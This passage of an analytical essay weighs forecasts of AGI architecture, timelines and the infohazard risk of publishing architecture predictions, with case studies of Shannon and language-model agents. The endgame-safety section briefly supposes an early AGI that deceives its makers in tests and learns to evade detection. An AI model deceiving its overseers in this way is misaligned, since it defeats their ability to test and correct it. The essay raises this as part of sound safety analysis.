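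A more important limitation for choosing an alignment method is that the rule predicts when a new paradigm will come but not what it will be. Alexander does think AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. He is much less sure that it will descend from language models. He is most confident in the broadest claims, which help researchers least in choosing between, say, reading a model's chain of thought and designing a reward function.

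He also expects AI companies to avoid the risk of a new paradigm as long as larger language models keep giving better results. If the results stop improving, he thinks companies will try the proposals they already have "lying around" until one works. In that case, the next paradigm is probably among the known proposals, and researchers could prepare for several of them without knowing which one will work.

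### What the rival forecasters expect

Most people in the field plan for language models, a term that here includes systems also trained on images, trained further by reinforcement learning, and given software tools. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes estimated that probably more than 95 per cent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see these models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. Many agree, if asked, that the algorithms might change in important ways, but Byrnes complains that they answer every other question as if no change were coming. The main argument for their view is that language models have kept improving as companies put in more computing power and research.

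Two well-known sceptics think the field made a mistake by turning to language models. As Alexander describes their positions, Yann LeCun thinks the first AGIs may well use deep learning but will not be language models, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects them to combine ideas from deep learning with something else. If LeCun is right, tools for studying the inside of neural networks might also work on AGI. They would probably apply to less of the kind of system Marcus expects, since part of it would work differently.

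Byrnes's own prediction departs further from current systems. He regards the human cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that can invent science and run companies. No one knows how it works, so he concludes that at least one powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered. In his view, imitating human text makes language models useful quickly but limits how far they can go beyond existing human knowledge. He thinks brain-like AGI will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he says nobody knows. In *My AGI safety research* (December 2026), he still held that the brain's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful.

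An obvious objection is that someone would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes replies that simple ideas sometimes stay hidden for a long time. His examples include wheels on suitcases and the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had resisted proof despite a million-dollar prize. In November 2026, the hypothesis was proved with the help of AI. The proof is consistent with Byrnes's point about hidden ideas, but it makes it harder to accept his expectation that language models will remain ordinary research aids like Google or a programmer's editing software.

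The first commenter on the post doubted that brain-like AGI is the most likely outcome, even if AGI turns out to be very different from language models. The commenter also expected early, weak versions of any new paradigm to work together with language models. Engineers could train a brain-like design to imitate huge amounts of text, even though human brains may not learn that way, because it would give useful results sooner.

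This would produce a mixed system, and some people predict that AGI will be mixed from the start. In one version, AGI combines about five kinds of neural-network block with a few dozen conventional algorithms that direct them, plus a dozen or two tools such as physics simulators and theorem provers. The transformer remains one of the blocks, partly because companies have invested so much in it. Other blocks handle tasks that the transformer does poorly, such as storing information over long periods. Researchers would then need safety methods for the whole system, because components that are safe separately can still behave badly together.

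Thane Ruthenis committed to even less about the design. In *A Bear Case*, from March 2025, Ruthenis predicted that language models would remain tools and that AGI would come from a different approach, at a rough guess in 5 to 15 years. That approach might be a slight change to language models or a completely new combination of neural networks and symbolic reasoning. Ruthenis added that AI solving mathematics might invalidate the rest of the forecast. AI has not solved all of mathematics, but in 2026 it solved some of its most famous open problems, so the forecast now looks much weaker by Ruthenis's own standard.

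LeCun, Marcus, Byrnes and Ruthenis all reject the claim that language models will simply grow into AGI. Even if they are right, researchers would still have to choose among the alternatives. Suppose that B in the worked example is three architectures, each with probability 0.1 and each needing a different method, and that there is no neutral method. A perfectly reliable forecaster tells researchers only whether the answer is A. If it isn't, they have to guess which of the three methods to use. Their overall chance of success is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 1/3 × 0.40 = 0.32, so this forecaster is worth exactly as much as the more specific one who was wrong a fifth of the time.

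### The record on deep learning

Safety researchers have a poor record of predicting how AI will be built. Many of the early ones did not expect deep learning to become the main route to powerful AI. They had some excuse, since deep learning was still a backwater in 2012, as Byrnes notes. But the mistake affected what they prepared for. Ten or twenty years ago they often discussed a scenario, whose best-known advocate was the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a small team builds a superintelligence with very little computing power. The strongest AI has instead come from large companies with huge data centres, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has counted this against Yudkowsky's judgement.

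Byrnes, by contrast, still expects something like the small-team scenario, because he thinks the brain-like paradigm will need only about as much computing power as one consumer graphics card. He also uses the history of deep learning to show how quickly an obscure approach can become dominant. By his account, language models did not exist in 2018, and five years later there was GPT-4. Ruling out brain-like AGI today because few people work on it could be a mistake, as ruling out neural networks for that reason would have been in 2012.

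Both lessons seem fair. The history shows that experts can be confident about the wrong paradigm, which should lower everyone's confidence, including Byrnes's. But some people did bet on neural networks early, and others correctly predicted that developers would turn language models into agents, so forecasting isn't hopeless. A researcher choosing a method might reasonably give the leading candidate a probability of 0.7, but not 0.95.

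### Whether short forecasts favour language models

If AGI is very close, there may be no time for a new paradigm. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a milestone close to AGI.

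Lifland and colleagues got their most important evidence from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. They took this to mean that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical level. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect that large by November.

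By Alexander's formula, an advance as large as the transformer has only a 10 per cent chance of arriving within a year (1 / (9 + 1)) and about an 18 per cent chance within two. So if experts lose their lead by the end of 2027, they will most likely lose it to a descendant of current language models. People who accept the short forecast should put more weight on alignment methods for those models.

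This reasoning is partly circular, however. Lifland and colleagues mostly extend trends in current AI systems, such as the quality of their research judgement, the share of Anthropic's research and development tasks that they automate, and how much faster staff say they work with AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the group's August forecast, drew on similar measures: the length of coding tasks that models can complete, how much they speed up programmers, and revenue. Anyone who extends these trends to AGI already assumes that the current kind of system can get there. If language models lack something essential, the trends could show no sign of it until shortly before they flatten.

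Progress on benchmarks has the same limitation. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks than people who expected it later. But it points out that someone could expect equally fast gains and still think AGI is far away if they consider benchmarks a poor measure of progress towards it. Byrnes, for example, could accept every point on the AI Futures Project's graphs and still hold his view.

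The METR estimate is harder for Byrnes to dismiss, because it concerns the pace of research and not a test score. It also raises the possibility that language models will become excellent AI researchers and discover the next paradigm themselves, perhaps within months. Language models would then replace human researchers, but the AI that surpasses everyone at everything might not be a language model. Byrnes considered this possibility in 2025 and disagreed, but added that he wasn't sure he even cared, because his concern is with what happens after the paradigm changes.

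The forecasts also change a lot. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his middle estimate for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Kokotajlo gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, but by November the whole group expected one in 2027. Each change made the forecast earlier, which suggests that the group had been too cautious, but shifts this large make it unwise to drop all work on other paradigms.

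A five-year research project can't help if AGI arrives in 2027, so the choice of such a project should depend on which architecture is likely if AGI takes longer than five years. A new paradigm is more probable in that case, partly because a long delay would suggest that language models had fallen short. Someone can therefore think AGI will probably be a language model and still reasonably spend five years on the alignment of brain-like AGI.

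### Endgame safety

Researchers will eventually learn the true architecture without any forecast, because someone will build the system. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, Byrnes uses "endgame safety" to mean the safety work that people could not do, or did not do, before the last moments, when they are experimenting with algorithms powerful enough to get irreversibly out of control. Some of this work has to wait. For example, engineers can't go through an AGI's source code and work out what a bug in each line would do until the code exists.

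Byrnes accepts that this work is necessary, and that researchers in the endgame will know more about how AGI works and may have early versions to test. But he disagrees that most safety research should therefore wait. He argues that endgame researchers will be in a severe hurry, because if they don't release their AGI soon, someone less careful probably will. Hiring also can't make up for the lost years, since ten times as many people seldom finish a job ten times as fast, and most new recruits would need training.

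Conceptual research is especially slow. Even after someone has a good idea, it may take years to persuade other people of it, and Byrnes gives evolution and plate tectonics as examples. Any supporting software also takes time to design, build and debug. An early result can also influence which kind of AGI people develop, whereas by the endgame one design may be so far ahead that no safer alternative can catch up.

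Having the real system does not guarantee a solution, either. Suppose an early AGI reliably deceives its makers in tests. They might train it in a way that only makes it better at avoiding detection. Or they might discover that their whole approach is wrong when they have no time to start again. Byrnes therefore thinks it is better to learn a solution earlier, even though researchers will understand the problem more fully later.

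Byrnes refuses to discuss some of his own forecasts of AGI's architecture, saying that his opinions on these matters are either wrong or infohazards. When alignment researchers tell him that the answers would help their work, he replies that they are trying to do endgame safety too soon. In a comment he illustrates the dispute with a "Secret Knowledge X", a key ingredient of AGI, which would allow another researcher to work out "Alignment Idea Y". He would keep X to himself. He argues that somebody will publish it sooner or later, and the researcher can work out Y then. If a company discovers X and keeps it secret, its own safety team can work out Y. Until one of these happens, researchers have plenty of other useful projects, and they can make plans for each possible answer.

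Byrnes's own case for early work counts against this advice. If conceptual research takes years, Alignment Idea Y may take years too, and a researcher who has to wait for X loses that time. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he estimates that a new paradigm would go from seeming irrelevant to reaching superintelligence in two years at most, and perhaps in almost no time. A researcher who learned X at the start of that period might not finish Y before it ended.

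The worked example can show how much this matters if we leave out the neutral method and assume that researchers who backed the wrong method can switch once the true architecture is known. Because they start late, their chance of success is 0.20 instead of 0.40. Without a forecast, the overall chance of success is then 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.34. With the forecaster who is right 80 per cent of the time, it is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.36. The early forecast adds 2 percentage points, half as much as when a late start was hopeless. If a late start were as good as an early one, the forecast would add nothing, and waiting, as Byrnes advises, would not lower the chance of success. His description of the endgame suggests that a late start would be much worse.

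Planning for each possible answer reduces the loss, because researchers can do part of the work on Y before they know whether they will need it. This works best when the list of candidates is short, and badly if X is something that nobody outside a small group has thought of. One commenter, who agreed with the post, saw a separate "minor tension" in that alignment research needs some results from more capable AI, to learn what AGI may look like and to test methods on. The commenter thought that if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for fifty years, alignment research would eventually have stopped progressing too.

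Byrnes also allows that the endgame may already have begun, if no important insight still separates current AI from AGI. He doubted this when he wrote the post, and some researchers find it much easier to believe now. If AGI will be a language model and will arrive in 2027, researchers with access to the leading models can already test their methods on something close to the real system. Those who expect brain-like AGI have no such system, but they can study the brain, as Byrnes does. He thinks they should finish as much of their work as possible while brain-like AI still looks irrelevant.

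## How a correct prediction could speed up unsafe systems

The commenter on Ozyrus's 2021 thread who withheld ideas about what current AI lacks argued that sharing them was "all downside". Sharing them would bring AGI slightly closer if they were right and would probably make no difference if they were wrong.

Decision theorists call this a dominance argument. One option dominates another if it is at least as good however the facts turn out, and better in at least one case. People with a dominant option can choose it without estimating probabilities, which is useful here because nobody knows how likely a particular prediction is to be right. But the argument leaves out two effects of sharing.

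| If the author shares a prediction that is | Effect the argument counts | Effect it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Right | AGI arrives slightly sooner | Alignment researchers can choose better methods |
| Wrong | None | People who believe the prediction waste effort on it |

When the prediction is right, the benefit to alignment could outweigh the lost time, so silence is not always the better option. The commenter partly accepted this. They were willing to reconsider if they came across safety work that depended on these ideas, and they had already hinted at earlier versions in their own safety writing.

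The omitted effect of a wrong prediction could be good or bad. A company that spends a year acting on the prediction may reach AGI later, which gives alignment researchers more time. But those researchers may also believe the prediction and spend the year on a method for a system that nobody will build. These effects may not cancel out, so the author has to estimate the size of each, beginning with the one the commenter feared.

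### From a statement to an earlier AGI

A prediction brings AGI forward only if several things happen. The prediction has to be true. People who are able to build AGI have to hear it, believe it, and move staff or computing power because of it. And without the statement, they would have reached the same idea later. If any of these conditions fails, there is no speed-up, so the estimate is a product:

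expected speed-up = chance that the prediction is true × chance that builders act on it because of this statement × counterfactual lead

The second factor covers whether builders hear the prediction, believe it and redirect their effort, assuming the prediction is true. The counterfactual lead is how much later builders would have found and used the idea if this person had not stated it.

Two illustrative cases, which differ only in the prediction's author, show how the formula works. In both, the prediction has an 80 per cent chance of being true and the lead is four months.

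| Author | Calculation | Expected speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 0.8 × 0.02 × 4 months = 0.064 months | About 2 days |
| Leading figure | 0.8 × 0.3 × 4 months = 0.96 months | About 29 days |

These are averages over very unequal outcomes. The obscure author has a 1.6 per cent chance of bringing AGI forward by four months and otherwise has no effect. The leading figure has a 24 per cent chance of the same speed-up.

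An 80 per cent chance of being right is also generous for a detailed prediction. The forecaster in the earlier example, who named both a class of system and its missing component, was only 18 per cent sure that both were right. At 18 per cent, the expected speed-up falls to under half a day for the obscure author and just under a week for the leading figure.

The lead has to be in reaching AGI, not just in having the idea. If AGI also needs a second component that will take two more years to invent, builders who get the first one four months early may finish no sooner. The same is true if they're waiting for a larger data centre.

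### Who is speaking

Byrnes thinks the hazard depends on what someone says, to whom, and in what context. If AGI needs a new paradigm, the biggest infohazards presumably concern what that paradigm is. But he expects somebody has already proposed the right paradigm and it hasn't caught on, perhaps because nobody has shown it working well, or because it seems implausible or confusing. So a random person who says the next paradigm is X is probably not spreading an infohazard, even if X is correct, because random people make such claims all the time and nobody listens.

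Byrnes would worry more about a prominent researcher giving a keynote at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. He would also worry more about someone who controls research funding, explains ideas unusually well, or publishes code that others can use immediately. Even an unknown student with a striking demonstration might influence builders more than a professor with an essay.

Some correct ideas are hard for the student to demonstrate in small training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes innovations that help little, or even do harm, in small runs and become more valuable as the runs grow. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, a design called mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A student working at the smaller scale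 would find a gain of 10 per cent, which sceptics could put down to chance, while a company working at the larger scale would find a fourfold gain. If an idea does harm at small scale, an honest test by the student could even persuade people that a correct prediction is wrong.

Other ideas need much less computing power. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computation each took to develop. Among innovations that used significant resources, the requirement doubled every year. Even so, Barnett concludes that limits on computing power alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, even limits as strict as eight of Nvidia's H100 chips or the total computation OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. People outside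 the leading companies can therefore find and test some valuable ideas. For an author who publishes such an idea with good results, 0.02 is probably too low.

Byrnes thinks that obscure researchers in theoretical neuroscience are doing the most infohazardous AI work in the world, even though their models do nothing very impressive. He reasons that a full understanding of the human brain would be a recipe for AGI, so each piece of that understanding is a step towards it, even if the piece does nothing by itself. He compares their work to developing the first rockets in a world that already has modern aircraft. The rockets would perform far worse than the aircraft, and for a long time they wouldn't work at all, because nobody would have invented the fuel.

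An obscure author's work can be dangerous even if almost nobody listens to it, because the counterfactual lead can be much longer than four months when few people are working on a problem. Suppose nobody else would have found the idea for five years. The obscure author's expected speed-up is then 0.8 × 0.02 × 60 = 0.96 months, the same as the leading figure's.

A published paper also remains available, so builders who ignore a neuroscience result now may return to it once they have the other pieces and can see what it is for. The 0.02 should therefore cover everyone who might act on the paper before AGI arrives, not only this year's readers. Still, someone who doubts that AGI will be brain-like should use a much lower figure than 0.8 for the chance that the idea is true.

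### Whether somebody else would soon have the idea

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who has worked at the alignment company Conjecture, argues that capabilities research is much more like an efficient market than alignment research is. In an efficient market, bargains are rare because so many people are looking for them. Likewise, so many people are trying to improve AI that an outsider will seldom find a good idea they have all missed. Someone has already tested most random ideas and found that they fail, give mixed results, or aren't worth the cost.

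Researchers find it hard to publish failures, so outsiders often can't see failed attempts. An apparent gap in the literature may be an idea that several doctoral students tried and gave up on when it didn't work. Millidge says people have often told him about ideas they considered extremely hazardous, which he recognised from the public literature, where they had been for years with mixed evidence in their favour.

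One commenter in the 2023 thread made a similar point more bluntly, saying that anyone who thinks up the obvious things to do and looks at AI papers six months later will find that researchers have tried them all. The commenter advised assuming that other people are already trying the idea or that it doesn't work. Chain-of-thought prompting fits this pattern, since more than one group thought of it at about the same time.

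If Millidge and the commenter are right, two factors in the formula are small. The lead for an obvious idea is a few months at most. The idea is also less likely to be correct than its author thinks, because builders would probably be using it already if it worked. This reasoning is most convincing for ideas that are easy to think of and take few resources to test.

Even the largest companies can miss an important mistake for years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, describes a mistake in training transformers that the field corrected only in 2022. Developers had been following a rule called Kaplan scaling to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training text. It led them to make their models too large and train them on too little text, which a newer rule, Chinchilla scaling, corrected. The post suggests that the correction took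 years partly because the mistake made little difference until training runs became huge. But the rule affected every large training run, and developers had a strong financial reason to check it. Someone who had noticed the mistake early and proved it to builders could have had a lead much longer than four months.

AI research has also become less open. Millidge argued, in part, that capabilities researchers freely share their work and build on each other's, though he noted that companies seemed to be starting to share less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a clear example. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

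Anthropic has commercial reasons to keep its methods secret whatever their effect on safety, but the redactions suggest that it knows useful things that at least some of its competitors don't. One company might learn nothing from an outsider's correct prediction, while another might save a year of work. Whether the prediction changes who is ahead depends on which builder hears it, because one that is far behind could gain a great deal and still not reach AGI first.

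### Shannon and the transistor

Forum users who discussed Millidge's essay disagreed about whether major discoveries depend on particular people. If they don't, one person's silence can delay a discovery only briefly. The users considered two pieces of work from Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone company AT&T.

Several groups were working on the problem that the transistor solved, and one participant in the discussion thought the historical record was strong evidence that many people were on the way to inventing it. If its inventors had kept it secret, others would probably have invented it soon after.

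The same participant thought Claude Shannon's information theory was very different, and knew of nobody else who was close to its central results. Before Shannon, people mostly assumed that different kinds of information needed different kinds of equipment. Shannon showed that any communication channel has a capacity and any signal has an entropy, both measurable in bits. As long as the entropy is less than the capacity, engineers can send the signal with almost no errors and very little overhead. Efficient error-correcting codes, which add a few digits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors, followed within a few years, and the inventor of the first one shared an office with Shannon.

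Others were less impressed, and thought Shannon was just one of the first people to meet a problem that someone else would soon have solved. Ralph Hartley had published a paper on the transmission of information in 1928. Error-correcting codes were not very practical before digital computers appeared in the 1940s, and until then telegraph operators could repeat a message or guess a garbled word from its context. An engineer could also have found a similar code by trial and error, without the theory.

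The participant who had praised Shannon replied that people can apply such codes by hand. Capacity was scarce on the noisy transatlantic telegraph lines of the nineteenth century, so five minutes of calculation would often have been worthwhile, yet nobody seems to have developed an efficient code.

That is fairly good evidence that Shannon was years ahead in theory, but weaker evidence that his work put practice years ahead. One of the sceptics didn't dispute the theoretical advance and doubted only that Shannon's work had made some practical task possible at least five years earlier. The practical lead is what matters for predictions about AGI, because a theory that nobody uses doesn't bring AGI closer.

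The participants came closest to agreement on why the two cases differ. Many people were trying to solve the problem behind the transistor, but hardly anyone realised that there was a general problem about information to solve. This suggests that the lead for an architecture prediction depends on how many people already see the problem it addresses. AI companies already know that their systems have trouble storing new skills permanently, so a prediction that AGI will need better memory probably has a short lead. A prediction that AGI will depend on a learning principle that few engineers have considered could have a lead of years. But engineers who don't see a problem are also less likely to listen to someone offering a solution, so builders are often unlikely to act on a prediction with a long lead.

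The forum users also disagreed about how much work remains after someone has the central idea. One argued that a few compact ideas generate whole fields, and that small groups can find them even though applying them takes far more people. A defender of Millidge replied that application matters more than theorists tend to think. Deep learning, for instance, advanced largely through more computing power and data, well ahead of any theory of why it worked. If the defender is right, a company that hears a correct prediction still has most of the work to do. Even so, if the company could not have begun that work without the idea, hearing it four months earlier would let the company finish about four months earlier.

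### How much of AI progress comes from ideas

Algorithmic progress, which means getting more capability from the same amount of computing power, has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). If so, ideas matter more than they would if AI improved mainly because companies built larger data centres. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post from outside the company, estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of AI progress.

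These figures make a good idea look more valuable, and therefore more dangerous to publish, but "algorithmic progress" covers much more than architecture. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured some of its parts separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The recipes also included details such as the learning rate, so changes in architecture accounted for only part of the 3.7-fold gain.

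Patel and Han's result probably understates what a new architecture can do. They used at most 10^19 operations per model, too few for the innovations Davidson describes to show much benefit. The period they studied also starts just after transformers replaced an older design, the LSTM, in 2017 and 2018. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, that change made a huge difference, which grows with scale. Most years bring many small improvements that no single prediction could reveal, but occasionally one design change matters enormously.

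Patel and Han also studied only pretraining, and some of the largest recent gains came from later training. Kaplan reports that three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning can produce gains like these without improving the pretrained model. A system's architecture, in the wide sense, includes what developers train it to do, so someone who had correctly predicted this use of reinforcement learning would have pointed builders towards a large improvement.

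### Faster rediscovery

While ideas have become more valuable, AI may be reducing the time other people take to find them. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If builders rediscover ideas twice as fast, a four-month lead shrinks to two months, or to between 1.3 and 3.1 months over the whole range. With a two-month lead, the leading figure's expected speed-up drops from 29 days to about 15, and the obscure author's from two days to one.

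The effect on researchers themselves may be larger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from the doubling:

1. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If better algorithms alone caused the doubling, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are about equally important, the increase in effective labour has to be roughly the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
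3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's best guess is about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from using the company's internal models. If discovery required only thought, a tenfold speed-up would cut a four-month lead to 12 days. But researchers also have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With ten times the labour and the same computing power, progress is about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55), and the lead falls to a little over a month. This is only a rough guide, because the equation describes a company's total progress, not the discovery of one idea.

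Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, because the company would have had a strong reason to expand its computing power for research at the same time. The exact split doesn't matter much for the counterfactual lead, because builders will find a missing idea sooner whether they have more experiments or faster researchers.

The acceleration may have another explanation. In November 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* pointed out that OpenAI's models had begun to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Perhaps both companies got a single boost from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, Anthropic about a year after OpenAI. If so, AI may not have shortened the time to rediscovery very much, and one of the richest AI companies needed about a year to get the full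 benefit of an approach that a competitor had already shown to work. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so outsiders can't easily settle the question.

Automated research could also make obscure predictions more dangerous. A company's staff have time to read only a few speculative posts, but AI agents could search thousands and test the promising ones. If this raised the chance that builders act on an obscure author's prediction from 0.02 to 0.2, while the lead fell to 1.1 months, the expected speed-up would be 0.8 × 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.176 months, or about five days, compared with two before. Byrnes's assumption that nobody listens to random people depends on the listeners being human and short of time, though no one has measured how often AI agents find good ideas this way.

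More organisations may also be able to use a published idea. After Kaplan's disclosure, backslashN (2026) worried in *backslashN's Shortform* about Plan A, a proposal for slowing AI development under international supervision. Plan A assumed that publishing algorithmic advances would be safe because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If leading models need less computation than people thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough. Another user replied that Kaplan's figure covers only "most" of the year's Claude models, so the most capable ones may have needed more. The number of builders who could exploit a published idea depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities require, and each improvement in algorithms lowers that amount.

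## Language-model agents as a test case

No one can check a prediction about how AGI will be built until somebody builds it. The closest test case is the prediction that people would turn language models into agents, which pursue goals over many steps, and that these agents would become the main route to AGI. The first part has come true, since the leading AI companies now build and sell such agents. No one knows yet whether one of them will be the first AGI. Some of the people who predicted this published their ideas and others kept quiet, so the case gives some evidence of how much a correct prediction helps builders and alignment researchers.

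### Who predicted it

Paul Christiano came to the idea by asking how to make a machine do what he wanted. In an early essay, *Implementing our considered judgment*, he imagined having a very powerful prediction algorithm. If he could use it to find the right answer to any question, he could build a machine that answered "What should the machine do?" and then did that. The predictor would only answer questions, and a simple program around it would turn the answers into actions. In the essay's example, the program still asks Christiano for help 1 per cent of the time and otherwise predicts what he would have said.

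Christiano has since pointed to two of his own posts, from early 2015 and from 2016, as descriptions of today's agents. The 2016 post describes training a model with human feedback, then having it solve harder problems by writing out its reasoning and splitting the task into parts. He concedes that the 2015 post contains some distracting simplifications, but thinks it describes agents in essentially the form that seemed most plausible in 2023.

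Christiano published the idea in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), which describes iterated amplification, a method that trains an AI on combined solutions to easier subproblems. Christiano and Dario Amodei were both at OpenAI, so people at one of the companies best able to build agents knew about splitting up tasks years before agents became popular.

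In 2021 David Shapiro published the book *Natural Language Cognitive Architecture: A Prototype Artificial General Intelligence*. A cognitive architecture is a model of how the abilities of a mind, such as memory and planning, work together. In *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, Seth Herd (2023) credits Shapiro with coining the term "natural language cognitive architecture" and with originating the idea of aligning such a system through goals written in ordinary language. Herd found the book only while researching his own article, and had not yet read it. The few LessWrong users who mentioned Shapiro's work had quickly dismissed it. This looks like the situation Byrnes describes, in which someone outside the main research groups names a promising design and hardly anyone listens.

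Herd gave the fullest account in April 2023. He had spent about two decades modelling how networks in the brain produce complex thought. He compared a language model to a person with excellent language who has no goals, no memory of past experiences, no senses and little ability to direct their own thinking. Engineers could supply what was missing with ordinary software around the model:

1. **Goals.** The user types a goal in English, and a script asks the model to split it into smaller ones.
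2. **Self-direction.** The model chooses an action for each smaller goal, such as searching the web. The script then asks the model whether the action worked, and the system either tries again or moves on.
3. **Memory.** The system saves text from earlier steps. When it meets a similar situation, it finds the passages that match and puts them back in front of the model.
4. **Tools.** The prompt lists other programs and shows how to call them. In a project called HuggingGPT, between 1 and 40 examples were enough for a model to start using such tools, though it still made frequent mistakes.

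Herd expected these parts to strengthen one another. For example, if an agent fails to order a hairbrush, the script can prompt the model to identify which part of the task went wrong, and the answer helps the agent find earlier orders from similar websites in its memory. He also sketched a rule for when to think harder. The agent estimates the reward and risk of an option, and if the balance is too low, it makes another forecast before it acts.

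Simple versions already existed by then. AutoGPT and BabyAGI were public programs that ran a language model in a loop of this kind, and both were limited and prone to error. Herd was therefore partly explaining why something hobbyists had just built would become important.

### What the prediction missed

In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, a shorter post from earlier that April, Herd expected that within a year the internet would be full of bots thinking up things to do and doing them. When he reviewed the post in late 2024, he found progress had been somewhat slower than he expected.

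The main reason was that chain of thought had not worked as well by default as he had expected. People reason step by step, but they seldom write down enough of the steps for a model to learn the skill from ordinary text. Models improved at it only after specialised training, as in OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Agents also had trouble with web pages, whose code is often messy, until developers gave them vision so they could see the page as a person would. And companies had been more eager to make better models than better agents.

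Herd had also thought that individuals and small businesses could contribute to progress, because it costs little to write a program around somebody else's model. Many people did write such programs, but once agents depended on specialised training, the companies that trained the models had a large advantage.

This missing ingredient seems to have mattered a great deal. Tillman (2026), writing for the research organisation Forethought, thinks letting models use more computing power while they answer has probably sped up overall AI progress. Developers have done this mainly through long chains of thought trained by reinforcement learning. So Herd named most of the components correctly, but a company following his article exactly would still have had to discover the training that made them work well together.

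### Herd's silence and his reversal

Herd has worried since about 2004 that people could use his research to build AGI, and he became increasingly reluctant to publish his full theories. In April 2023 he wrote that he and probably many others had limited their discussion of language-model agents because they considered the approach an infohazard. He changed his mind once AutoGPT and HuggingGPT were out, writing that "the infohazard cat is pretty much out of that bag".

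He gave another reason for speaking that would have applied just as well a few years earlier. He said the general principles by which the brain's systems work together are not very complicated, and well-known neuroscience papers already cover all of them. If that is right, he kept very little secret by staying silent. A company with a few neuroscientists could have found the same principles in the journals, although it might not have thought to apply them to language models.

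The silence did do harm, first to Herd's own thinking. Because he had not discussed the approach with anyone, he had "failed to think through the upsides and downsides" for AI progress and alignment. When he published, he asked readers to test his claims and help him improve them. He knew of nobody working on the alignment of these agents, and told a commenter that he had hoped alignment researchers would get ahead of the technology. The commenter had noticed the same lack of effort and was looking for people to work with.

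A researcher who was building language-model tools for alignment work said that some people had known language-model agents would probably appear soon, but that their arrival "seems to have blindsided a lot of people concerned about alignment". The researcher worried that this could happen again if safety researchers kept ideas from one another while capabilities researchers discussed them openly, but still thought that, on balance, infohazard policies should stay as they were for the time being.

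This is one person's impression, and secrecy may not have been the main cause of the surprise. Christiano's posts and Shapiro's book were public, but most of the alignment researchers who were surprised had apparently not read them or not believed them. Safety researchers can overlook a public prediction for the same reasons that builders do.

Alignment researchers also did not rush to work on agents once the subject was open. In late 2024, more than a year and a half after his first post, Herd still wanted more people thinking about the problems specific to agents. Many were working on aligning the underlying models, which he agreed was useful for agents too. This is weak support for the premise that early knowledge changes what researchers do. If working prototypes and several detailed articles led so few researchers to work on agents, a 2021 article about a system that did not yet exist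 would probably have led even fewer to do so. It could have helped Herd and a handful of others start earlier, which might have had some value in such a small field.

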